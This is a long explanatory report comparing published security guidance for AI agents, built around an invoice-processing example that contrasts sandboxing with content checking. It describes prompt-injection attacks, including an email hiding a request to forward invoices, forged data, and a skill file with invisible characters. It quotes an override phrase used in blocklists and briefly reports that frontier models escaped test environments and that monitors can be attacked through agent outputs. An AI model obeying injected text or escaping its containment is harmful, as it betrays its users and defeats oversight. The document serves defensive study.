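# Security standards for AI agents: why sandboxing is common practice and content checking is not

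## What an AI agent does and what has to be protected

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop that lets it call tools and act on the results. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such a system as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools. The notice covers only agents whose actions make lasting changes outside the agent. Coding assistants that edit files, browser assistants that fill in forms, and email assistants that send replies all fit that description. If one of these agents goes wrong, it may delete a directory or write to a customer, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

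An agent can be harmed by the code it runs and by the content it reads. Developers largely agree that the code should run in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. They have no comparable agreement on how to check the content. This difference stems partly from how an agent works.

### One turn of the loop

The software around the model, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. The context is all the text the model receives at one step: instructions, user messages, documents, tool results and memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a turn from start to finish. Other agents work in much the same way.

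Suppose a company uses an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent can read the supplier mailbox, run code on the attached invoices and send email. An employee asks it to read the morning's emails, add up what the company owes and email the accounts department a list of payments to make.

1. The harness assembles the context: the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the working environment, any earlier conversation and finally the employee's request. In Codex each message carries a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.
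2. The harness sends the context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it asks to fetch the new emails. The model runs nothing itself; it produces text that names a tool and supplies the arguments.
3. The harness runs the tool.
4. The harness appends the tool's output to the context and sends the longer context back to the model. In Codex the old input is an exact prefix of the new one, so the suppliers' emails now sit just below the employee's request.
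5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call.

One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. In the invoice example, later calls run a script that reads amounts off the PDFs, and the last one sends the list. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter set of items that stands in for the conversation. Some agents also keep notes from one session to the next. A sentence from a supplier's email can therefore reappear in another form after the email is gone from the context.

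### Instructions and data in one stream

The problem arises at step 4, where the employee's request and the suppliers' emails reach the model as a single sequence of text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, points out that harnesses put textual separators between inputs of different trust levels, but the model still processes them all together. Untrusted text can imitate trusted text. A role label may make the model more likely to favour the employee's instructions over the supplier's, but it does not guarantee this.

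Engineers have solved this problem before, in telephone networks and databases. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, which let callers operate the switch by whistling. Signaling System 7, which became a phone standard in the 1980s, moved the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine can never interpret the input as a command.

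David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that such a cure can be applied to language models. He wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that a model has no separate machinery for instructions and for data. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He concludes that developers may never fully eliminate the problem and should plan for some remaining risk. This is a hedged judgement about current models, but it follows fairly directly from how the loop works.

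Prompt injection exploits this. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) defines prompt injection as an attack that relies on joining untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's own user and types in the hostile text. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and doesn't need access to the system. The victim is then often the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form when most people assumed that the attacker would be the user.

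### Two supplier emails

Two of the emails in the morning's batch come from fraudsters.

The forwarding email contains an ordinary covering note and, further down, a request to forward every invoice in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model treats that request as part of its task, it uses the mail tool to send the invoices outside the company. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, uses nearly the same example to illustrate indirect injection.

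The bank-account email contains an invoice that gives the fraudster's account number for payment. The email contains no instructions for the agent and no hidden content. The agent copies the number into its list, as it should with any invoice, and the accounts department pays the fraudster.

A notation from Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, makes the difference exact. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the data that a tool or the agent generates itself (the sender field of an email, say), and $D_U$ the data that an outsider can write (the body of the email). The attacker places text $D_A$ inside $D_U$. An injected instruction succeeds when the model's output is almost what it would have been had $D_A$ stood among the instructions:

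$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx LLM(I \,\|\, D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

That is the forwarding email. Choi and colleagues add another attack, in which the model behaves as if $D_A$ were trusted data:

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A, D_U))$$

For instance, the body of an email could contain text formatted to look like the record of a second email, with a known supplier's address in the sender field. The model would then rely on a message that the mail server never received. Choi and colleagues found that defences that stop injected instructions often miss this kind of forgery.

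The bank-account email works without either shift. $D_A$ stays in the email body, the model correctly treats it as a statement by the sender, and the damage comes from relying on that statement. Choi and colleagues count forged data as prompt injection, but a narrower definition covers only text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The narrower definition is useful because it separates attacks that need different defences.

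False statements are also hard to filter out. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 4,200 pairs of business emails in which the two versions differed by a single clause. One version claimed an authority that the user had not granted, for example that company policy had pre-authorised the email assistant to send acknowledgements. The other made a neutral request. Two injection classifiers from Meta scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance. The test was hard by design, since the classifiers were given only the email, and whether its claim was false depended on what the user had authorised. But any filter that examines only the email lacks the same information. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports the same gap for agents that search the web and write up what they find. It lists several attacks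 that contain no instructions, one of them thirteen words long, so separating instructions from data does not stop them.

Even an explicit instruction is not always an attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is material to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out what the document says. A check that examines the document without the task cannot distinguish these cases.

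### Execution and content

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) usefully distinguishes injection analysis, which concerns what can reach the agent, from containment, which concerns what the affected process can reach afterwards. The same distinction divides all of agent security into problems of content and problems of execution.

Execution concerns what the agent's code can reach. The invoice agent runs scripts on files from strangers, and a malicious PDF or a badly written script might open the payroll folder or upload it somewhere. Without interpreting the invoice's contents, a sandbox can block access to the folder, and egress control, which limits the outside addresses a sandboxed program may contact, can block the upload.

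Content concerns what the agent is led to believe or do. The forwarding email doesn't break through any barrier, because the mail tool exists to send mail and the harness runs it as designed. The tool may also be outside the sandbox. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting agents to outside tools and data, have to enforce their own limits.

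The two problems overlap because injected text can lead an agent to write and run harmful code, and the sandbox then limits the damage. Frontier Model Forum observes that an injection with little effect on a tightly sandboxed agent could cause a data leak from one with broad access to files and stored credentials. But the sandbox helps only when the harm passes through something it controls. In the bank-account email example it doesn't, because the list goes to the right department, in the right format, through a permitted tool. Chang and colleagues write that checking tool names or the order of actions cannot show that the arguments are correct, and that an expected payment can still go to the wrong account.

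### Is it genuine, and is it safe to act on?

The field has no settled name for what the content side needs, so this report uses "content integrity" as a working term. It means assurance that what enters and leaves an agent's context is unaltered, comes from its stated source, and is not written to misdirect the agent. Whether content is authentic and whether it is written to misdirect are separate questions that need quite different answers.

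Cryptography can check whether a text is unaltered and comes from its stated source. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the fingerprint. NIST describes using hashes for training data, where the provider publishes the hashes and the downloader checks the files against them. A digital signature adds a secret key, so a successful check also shows that the key's holder signed the file.

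No signature can establish whether the text is safe to act on. If the fraudster has taken over a real supplier's mail system, the bank-account email may arrive with a valid signature. Chang and colleagues describe an attack that used a "skill", a file of instructions that an agent loads to do a certain kind of job. The attacker took a legitimate skill on security practices from a collection curated by OpenAI and inserted invisible characters that directed the agent, Claude, to run a command. Checking the file against the original author's signature would have exposed the change, but if the author had inserted the characters, the signature would have been valid.

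Wrongly rejecting legitimate content also does harm. A new supplier without a signature may send an honest invoice. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of a refund request which states that the department head has approved it. An agent cut off from all outside content will ignore the approval even when it is real. They argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests, because the agent lacks the evidence to tell the two apart when it has to decide.

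The argument depends heavily on that lack of evidence. A harness that can look up the supplier's account number in the company's own records has evidence that did not come from the attacker. This helps a good deal with the bank-account email, but suppliers do change banks, so a mismatch is a reason to telephone the supplier rather than proof of fraud.

Information about where a text came from can get lost inside the agent. Chang and colleagues warn that if the model saves a rule from a stranger's document into its long-term memory, the rule may re-enter a later context as trusted guidance.

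### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

A deterministic control is a rule that always gives the same answer for the same input, such as a blocked address. A probabilistic control is right only some of the time. The usual example is a trained classifier acting as a validator, which is code or a model that examines one item of content and returns a verdict before the harness passes the item on. Applied to the two emails, some typical controls come out like this:

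| Control | Kind | Forwarding email | Bank-account email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around the invoice scripts | Deterministic | No effect if the mail tool sits outside it | No effect |
| List of permitted mail recipients | Deterministic | Blocks the forwarding | No effect, since the recipient is correct |
| Signature check on incoming mail | Deterministic | Stops impostors, but not a hijacked supplier account | Same |
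| Injection classifier | Probabilistic | Catches some wordings | Has no instruction to find |
| Comparison with the account on file | Deterministic | No effect | Flags the number, along with genuine changes of bank |

A deterministic rule can still be a poor one. A filter that rejects any email containing "ignore previous instructions" always treats the same email the same way, but David C warns against relying on lists of blocked phrases because an attacker can endlessly reword the attack. Deterministic controls are not limited to execution, as the comparison of account numbers shows, but they are easier to apply to it. A program can check whether an address is on a list, but it generally cannot determine whether a supplier's letter is honest. Frontier Model Forum also finds the execution environment and tool access well suited to deterministic controls, and attributes the unpredictable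 failures to the model and the harness. David C advises relying more on deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do, and less on keeping malicious text away from the model.

### What people mean by "standard"

Vendors and officials often call a security measure for agents an "industry standard", but they use the phrase for four different things. A formal standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on managing information security, is a document that a recognised standards body has adopted through a set procedure. Official guidance is voluntary advice from a public agency, such as NIST's taxonomy of attacks. An open specification is a published technical description that anyone can implement, and a single company can write one, as Anthropic did with MCP. Common practice is what most developers do, whether or not anyone has written it down.

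Even careful writers blur these meanings of "standard". David C cites an "ETSI standard" for AI security, but ETSI, a European standards body, issued the document as a technical specification. The Frontier Model Forum calls MCP an open-source standard in a brief whose title refers only to "emerging practices". A vendor that calls sandboxing the industry standard for agents can point to common practice, but one that says the same of an injection filter may mean only that some agency's guidance recommends filtering, without specifying whose filter to use or how well it has to work.

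## What the published security guidance asks for

Between August 2025 and October 2026, public agencies and industry bodies issued a good deal of guidance on securing AI agents, almost all of it voluntary. For execution, the guidance specifies controls that developers can build, such as narrow permissions, a list of permitted network addresses, and separate credentials for each agent. For content, it mostly offers general instructions such as "validate" and "flag", with no agreed method for carrying them out and no figure for how well a check has to work.

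US documents from autumn 2026 also use an unusual term, because an executive order of September 29 told federal departments and agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST gave *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* its present name on October 20 as a result, but left its earlier publications unchanged. The term does not indicate how capable a system is, and the renamed project still covers ordinary predictive models. An "SI agent" in a US document from October is therefore the same kind of system as an "AI agent" in one from January.

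### What NIST has asked and what it has yet to write

NIST's request for information on agent security, published on January 8, 2026, contains questions and no requirements. Comments closed on March 9. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* describes the replies as input to future voluntary guidelines. (CAISI was then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that works on agents.)

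In the background to its questions, NIST describes two kinds of measures that organisations had already begun to take. Some come from ordinary cybersecurity and mostly limit what an agent can access. They include least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs, and zero trust, which checks every request, even one from inside the organisation's own network. Others, which NIST calls "novel approaches", mostly deal with the content an agent reads. NIST's examples are instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above those of users and third parties, and agent designs that rely on trusted models.

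The questions are uneven in the same way. About the deployment environment, NIST asks how an operator could constrain an agent's access, how to monitor the environment, and whether anyone has working methods for undoing an agent's unwanted actions. About content, it lists "measures to enhance model robustness to prompt injections" as one category of control and asks how mature such methods are. It puts "management of sensitive and untrusted data" under human oversight, along with approvals for consequential actions. NIST gives no reason for this placement, but it is reasonable if nobody has a reliable automatic check.

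In May, NIST published a summary of the replies as NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that security worries hold back adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. The most common position in the filings was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

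NIST had already started on such an extension, an overlay for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular technology. US federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their own systems, while private companies adopt it by choice or by contract. A finished overlay for agents would therefore have more authority than most of the documents discussed below, at least inside the US government.

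No such overlay exists yet. NIST released a concept paper for the project in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. As of October 20, 2026, that is the only outline on the project page, and NIST still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among its "proposed use cases". The stated aim is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. "Integrity" here traditionally means that nobody has altered the information without permission. The bank-account email would meet that definition because it arrives as the fraudster wrote it.

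### Permissions, addresses and identities

Six cyber agencies published the broadest advice for ordinary organisations. On May 1, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's announcement (2026) emphasises limiting agents' autonomy, layering defences, managing identities and monitoring continuously. According to *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, the document is 30 pages long, makes more than 100 recommendations and is not legally binding.

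The agencies assume an agent will sometimes behave unexpectedly. According to Mayer Brown, they advise organisations to begin with low-risk, clearly defined tasks and to prioritise resilience over efficiency. Organisations should never give an agent broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should isolate it where they can. Each agent should have a verifiable identity, the access its current task needs, and temporary credentials for sensitive actions. A person should approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences. The agencies also want an independent system to compare the agent's reports with the system logs, so that monitoring doesn't depend on the agent's own account of itself.

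For the invoice agent, this might mean read-only access to one mailbox, a credential that expires after the morning's run, and someone in accounts who approves the payment list. The mailbox limit and the expiring credential don't protect against the bank-account email. The approver might catch it, but only if they check the account number against something other than the agent's list.

NIST's work on identity develops this part of the advice. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The concept paper, released as an initial public draft on February 5, drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. On October 27, three NIST staff and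 a colleague from the research organisation MITRE published ten "design tenets" on a NIST blog.

Under the tenets, each agent has its own identity, separate from that of the person it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a log it cannot alter. The tenets also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, which is the part most relevant to prompt injection.

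Biometric Update gives the example of a "confused deputy", a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into misusing it. The forwarding email tries to turn the invoice agent into one, because the fraudster can't read the mailbox but the agent can. NIST's remedy combines delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. In the invoice example it could work as follows:

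1. The employee delegates a narrow task, and the agent receives permission to read the supplier mailbox and to write to the accounts department.
2. The model reads the forwarding email, takes its request as part of the task, and asks for a message to an outside address.
3. A policy component outside the model looks up the agent's permissions and finds no entry for that address.
4. The component refuses, whatever reason the model gives for the request.

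The invoices stay inside the company even though the model has been completely fooled by step 2. This is presumably what NIST means by "guardrails alone are insufficient". The bank-account email gets through because every step the agent takes on it is permitted.

The tenets are specific partly because the underlying problems are old. NIST wrote in the first post of the series that many of the difficulties have troubled identity management for decades. But it acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The project is meant to close that gap and produce a practice guide with example implementations built from commercial products.

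The strictest advice on execution is for the laboratories that build the most capable agents. On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies advise operators to limit each agent to the access its task requires, use single-use infrastructure where possible, and restrict network access to a strict list of permitted addresses, with traffic routed through a monitored gateway. They also advise operators to watch especially for ways an agent could copy its model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or run a model unmonitored.

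The reasoning behind this, quoted in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, is that operators should build their controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". That assumption goes well beyond the May guidance, which plans for agents that misbehave or fall victim to attackers. It also fits what several frontier companies had reported during the summer, that their models had escaped from test environments. National Law Review calls the October document the first government effort to help designers and deployers with the risks of agents, but that description overlooks the six agencies' guidance.

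### Two meanings of "validate"

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives the clearest statement of what deployers should do about content. In its brief of June 3, 2026, the Forum says they can draw on "validating inputs and outputs", which it lists with sandboxing and least privilege among "established, deterministic, and infrastructure-level" practices. Later, under probabilistic controls, it describes classifiers that "flag attacks" in a model's inputs and outputs.

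These passages look inconsistent because the word "validate" covers two different jobs. SP 800-53 has long used it in its control on input validation, which asks an organisation to check that inputs match a specified format and content, such as an allowed character set, a maximum length or a numerical range. The invoice agent's harness could make this kind of check by rejecting a negative total or an account number with too few digits, and the same input would always get the same result. The other job is deciding whether a paragraph is meant to redirect the agent, which a classifier can only estimate.

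Both fraudulent emails would pass a format check because their text is well formed and the fraudster's account number has the right number of digits. A buyer who sees "input validation" in a list of established deterministic practices may expect a product that makes estimates to be as reliable as a format check.

The Forum writes that robust agent security "should not rely on detection alone", because research on prompt injection is still maturing. It recommends deterministic controls outside the model's reasoning, supplemented by classifiers where those controls alone would restrict the agent too much to be useful. It also describes other measures that "some developers" use to handle content, such as transforming untrusted text to show the model where it came from, inspecting the model's reasoning for signs of injection, and refusing to fetch web links that aren't already publicly indexed.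 The Forum doesn't ask anyone to adopt a particular one of these measures.

When the Forum applies its advice to an email agent, it shifts back towards controls on execution. It suggests letting the agent process mail only from trusted senders, restricting its access to the inbox, or allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. The restriction on senders is a kind of content rule, but it judges an email only by its source. It would also stop the agent from processing a legitimate invoice from a new supplier. The Forum acknowledges this kind of loss and leaves the deployer to weigh it.

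The six agencies' advice on content is less definite than their advice on access. They recognise indirect prompt injection through services connected to the web, and they list misleading instructions and deceptive inputs among the ways agents can go wrong. In Mayer Brown's summary, the agencies recommend organising an agent's instructions clearly, grounding its responses in reliable data sources, and attending to "input management" during development. Grounding, which means having the model base its answer on particular documents, helps when a model invents an account number, but not in the invoice example, where the problem is in the document itself. The agencies also concede that gaps in security tools and standards persist.

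NIST's identity project considers a different idea, which is to keep a record of content's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project's concept paper includes "maintaining provenance of user prompts and data sources" as a topic, to support decisions about what an agent may do. With such a record, a harness could require a person's approval for any payment whose account number came from an outside email, without deciding whether the email was deceptive. The concept paper raises provenance as a subject for the project to explore and doesn't specify a format for the record.

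A provenance record would also need cooperation from publishers. The Frontier Model Forum lists this among its open problems and suggests that new web standards may be needed to let websites declare which content they intend for AI agents. Such a declaration would help an agent identify the content meant for it, but not determine whether that content is true.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 9, 2025. The hijacking of an agent's goal is ranked first, and the poisoning of its memory and context is a separate entry. OWASP also maintains a Top 10 for LLM Applications, and the August 2026 version gives weight to recorded incidents. These lists are useful for deciding what to work on first. But entries are ranked by how serious or common a problem is, and a product that claims to "cover the OWASP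 Top 10" may still stop very few injections.

### The legal duty in Europe

The European Union has put part of this into law. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model produce mistakes. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure, but usually not an assistant that adds up invoices.

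Article 15 is binding, but it states an outcome and leaves the technical detail to standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing. Once the EU has formally cited a standard under the Act, a developer who follows it is legally presumed to have met the duties it covers. The wording on content in these standards therefore matters more than the wording in any of the US documents. If the cybersecurity standard asks only for "appropriate" input checks, a developer could gain the presumption with a weak filter. A test set by the standard could become the common reference that the field lacks.

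Two other formal documents cover some of the same topics. ETSI's EN 304 223 is a full European Standard, which ranks above the technical specification that David C called a standard. It sets voluntary baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in general, including principles on securing infrastructure, documenting data, models and prompts, and monitoring a system's behaviour. ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance from the international standards bodies on security threats to AI systems. Guidance of this kind makes recommendations, whereas certification normally needs requirements that an auditor can check.

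### Incidents that begin with an injected instruction

In the October practices, the agencies coined the term "SI control incident" for when an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. According to The Vanguard USA, an action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it.

Under that wording, an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed. National Law Review reads the definition this way and adds that it also covers actions produced by a deliberately backdoored model. An executive at the security vendor Mitiga reads it the same way in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* and calls the exclusion a blind spot. If the invoice agent forwards the company's invoices because of instructions in a fraudster's email, the event is not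 an SI control incident, but it may well be one if the agent sends the same invoices to the same address because it decided, unprompted, that an outside backup would be helpful.

In a cybersecurity incident, the older category, someone attacks a system, whereas in a control incident the AI system itself causes the problem. National Law Review notes that the two can overlap, for example when an agent breaks into another company's system. An agent that follows an injected instruction is the victim of an attack, so the case fits the older category reasonably well. The exclusion is therefore poor evidence that the agencies think prompt injection unimportant.

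But the guidance for the older category is not ready for agents either. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main publication on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Prompt injection would presumably belong in the part on cybersecurity, which NIST has yet to publish. The road map came out of a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports one of its findings, that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection.

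The distinction will also be awkward to apply. When an alert shows that the agent has sent invoices to an unknown address, the responders can't yet tell which kind of incident they have. They need to find the text, if any, that caused the action, and by then the original email may no longer be in the agent's context. The October practices help because they call for operators to keep tamper-resistant logs from which investigators can reconstruct an agent's tool calls and reasoning. A company would benefit from keeping such logs whichever definition applies.

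One recommendation in the October practices does treat text as a possible attack. The agencies advise operators to assume that a monitored model's outputs may contain exploits aimed at the monitor. A monitor that is a language model is as vulnerable to prompt injection as the agent. The agencies ask operators to attack their own monitors, using both human testers and AI systems, before relying on them.

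### Whether anyone could fail the test

Suppose the company that runs the invoice agent tells an auditor that the agent can reach only a short list of network addresses. The auditor can test this by running a program in the agent's environment that tries to contact an address off the list. If the connection succeeds, the claim is false. Each attempt gives a clear result, but the auditor should try several routes because a careless configuration might block one and leave another open.

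The company also claims that it validates the agent's inputs. The auditor finds only a list of blocked phrases, the kind of filter that David C warns against. But the auditor can't easily say that the company has broken the Frontier Model Forum's advice to validate inputs, because the advice doesn't specify a method, a set of attacks to test, or the share of those attacks that the filter must catch.

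A usable threshold would need at least two numbers, one for the share of attacks caught and one for the share of legitimate messages wrongly blocked. If it set only the first, a filter could meet it by rejecting every email. The threshold would also need an agreed set of attacks and a rule on whether attackers may revise their wording after seeing the filter's decisions. The Forum acknowledges that many agent security issues "lack standardized benchmarks or adversarial testing methodologies". The six agencies call for evaluation methods designed for agents, which suggests they didn't regard the existing ones as sufficient.

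The October practices come closest to a conformance test, though mainly for containment. Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should validate that the monitors, logs, address lists and shutdown mechanisms work, which is a yes-or-no question. National Law Review adds that operators should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the events that led to it.

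A company could apply this replay to content by sending the forwarding email to the repaired agent again. That is a sensible minimum, but it would show protection against only one wording. The replay is much more informative when the repair is a rule that blocks all outside recipients, because the rule doesn't depend on the wording.

The contrast between execution and content is easy to overstate, because limits on execution also require judgement. "Least privilege" sets no numeric threshold, so someone has to decide what access a task needs. An auditor can confirm that the harness enforces the written permissions, but that doesn't show they were well chosen. If the company has given the invoice agent access to the payroll folder for no good reason, even a perfect sandbox will allow it.

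There are also reasons to keep the wording on content loose. The guidance covers agents as different as a coding assistant and a customer-service bot, and a fixed pass mark might suit neither. Attackers adapt, so a benchmark could go out of date while products still advertised their scores on it. A public body that endorsed a pass mark too early might certify filters that fail against a determined attacker. These are good reasons not to publish a pass mark in 2026, but weaker reasons for using the word "validate" without explaining which of its two meanings applies.

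This looseness could cause trouble if the voluntary guidance becomes mandatory. National Law Review predicts that the October practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. Mayer Brown makes a similar but more cautious prediction about the May guidance. Both are lawyers' forecasts, and no court decision supports them yet. But if a contract requires a vendor to "validate all inputs", the customer would have little to rely on after the fraudster has been paid. Requiring a list of permitted recipients would at least settle who was at fault for the forwarded invoices.

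The documents compare as follows:

| Document | Issuer and date | Force and stage | On execution | On content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information on agent security | NIST, January 2026 | No requirements; comments closed in March | Asks how to constrain, monitor and undo agents' actions | Asks how mature defences against prompt injection are |
| NIST AI 800-5 | NIST, May 2026 | Summary of comments | Commenters find existing principles still relevant | Commenters want those principles adapted to agents |
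| SP 800-53 overlays for agents | NIST, project begun in 2025 | Still proposed use cases in October 2026 | To adapt existing controls | No agent-specific controls yet |
| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Six cyber agencies, May 2026 | Voluntary; published | Narrow access, isolation, temporary credentials, human approval | Reliable data sources and input management |
| Incident practices | NIST, NSA and CISA, October 16, 2026 | Voluntary; published | Strict address list, monitored gateway, tested shutdown | Treats monitored outputs as possible attacks; definition leaves out prompt injection |
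| Identity tenets | NIST, October 27, 2026 | Voluntary blog post; practice guide to follow | Separate identities, revocable access, deterministic decisions | Guardrails alone "insufficient" |
| AI Act, Article 15 | European Union, 2024 | Binding for high-risk systems; supporting standards in preparation | Resistance to outside interference | Measures against inputs designed to cause errors |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Voluntary European Standard | Secure infrastructure | Documentation of data, models and prompts |
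| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | Guidance | Addresses security threats to AI systems in general | Same |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP, December 2025 | Voluntary ranking of risks | Includes unexpected code execution | Includes goal hijacking and poisoned context |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP, August 2026 | Voluntary ranking, weighted by incidents | Ranks risks | Ranks risks |
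| *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* | Frontier Model Forum, June 2026 | Industry brief | Sandboxing, least privilege, limits on network access | "Validating inputs and outputs"; classifiers that "flag attacks" |

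## How a sandbox confines an agent and what it lets through

The sandbox enforces most of the limits that an auditor can test. How well it enforces them depends on how it is built and configured, and even a perfect sandbox lets some harm through.

### One command in the sandbox

The invoice agent has saved the morning's attachments in its workspace folder. The model has written a short script that reads amounts and account numbers from the PDFs and sends any scanned pages to an outside text-recognition service. The harness now has to run that script.

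Suppose one PDF exploits a bug in the library that opens it, and an attacker's code takes over the script. Sandbox designers plan for this. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox for agent jobs and assumes that the attacker controls everything inside it, including the agent. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) assumes the same for a macOS sandbox and adds that it doesn't matter why the agent turned hostile.

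The sandbox first limits which files and processes the script can reach. Without it, the attacker's code could open any file that the employee's account can open, perhaps including the payroll folder. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes how Linux namespaces help by giving a process its own view of resources such as process IDs and network interfaces. Another Linux feature, Landlock, restricts a process to particular file paths. The harness could limit the script to reading the Python installation and using the workspace. The kernel, the core of the operating system, would then block the script from opening the payroll folder.

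These rules have to be in place before the script starts. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that applies Landlock to agents' commands and holds each new process until its restrictions are ready. When Ghosh's Tracekit Box copies a workspace into the sandbox, it also skips files that usually hold credentials, such as SSH keys.

The next restriction covers system calls, which a program uses to ask the kernel to open a file, send data or start another process. The kernel is large, and a bug in the code behind any call might let the attacker take over the whole machine. A filter called seccomp-bpf refuses the calls that the script doesn't need. Agache and colleagues cite research that found that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code, so blocking the rarely used calls should remove much of the risk. But a strict filter also breaks legitimate software. A trivial Linux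 program needs 15 different system calls, whereas a typical installation of Ubuntu 15.04 needed 224.

Resource limits stop the script from using up the machine's memory or starting thousands of processes. Linux usually enforces them through control groups, or cgroups. Sandlock runs without administrator rights and tracks processes and memory itself. In a test with a limit of four processes and 64 MB of memory, it blocked attempts to exceed either one. Wang and Zheng consider this good enough for buggy code but recommend cgroups against an attacker who is trying to exhaust the kernel's memory.

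### The way out to the network

The script still has to reach the text-recognition service. Many sandboxes give it no direct connection and send its traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that connects on its behalf. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes file isolation and network isolation as the two boundaries of the sandbox in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

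A list of permitted addresses sounds simple, but a careless implementation leaves several ways round it. In Tracekit Box, a connection to a service on the list goes roughly as follows:

1. The script asks the proxy for the service by name. The script can't look up the name itself, because an attacker can smuggle data out in the names a program looks up.
2. The proxy finds the name on the list and looks up its numerical address.
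3. The proxy refuses the connection if the address belongs to the company's internal network or to the cloud provider's metadata service, from which programs can often obtain credentials. It does this even if somebody has put the address on the list.
4. A separate program, which the agent can't reach, approves the connection and signs a record of the decision.
5. The proxy connects to the exact address it checked, so an attacker can't point the name somewhere else in the meantime.
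6. The proxy checks that the server name in the encrypted connection's opening message matches the name the script asked for.

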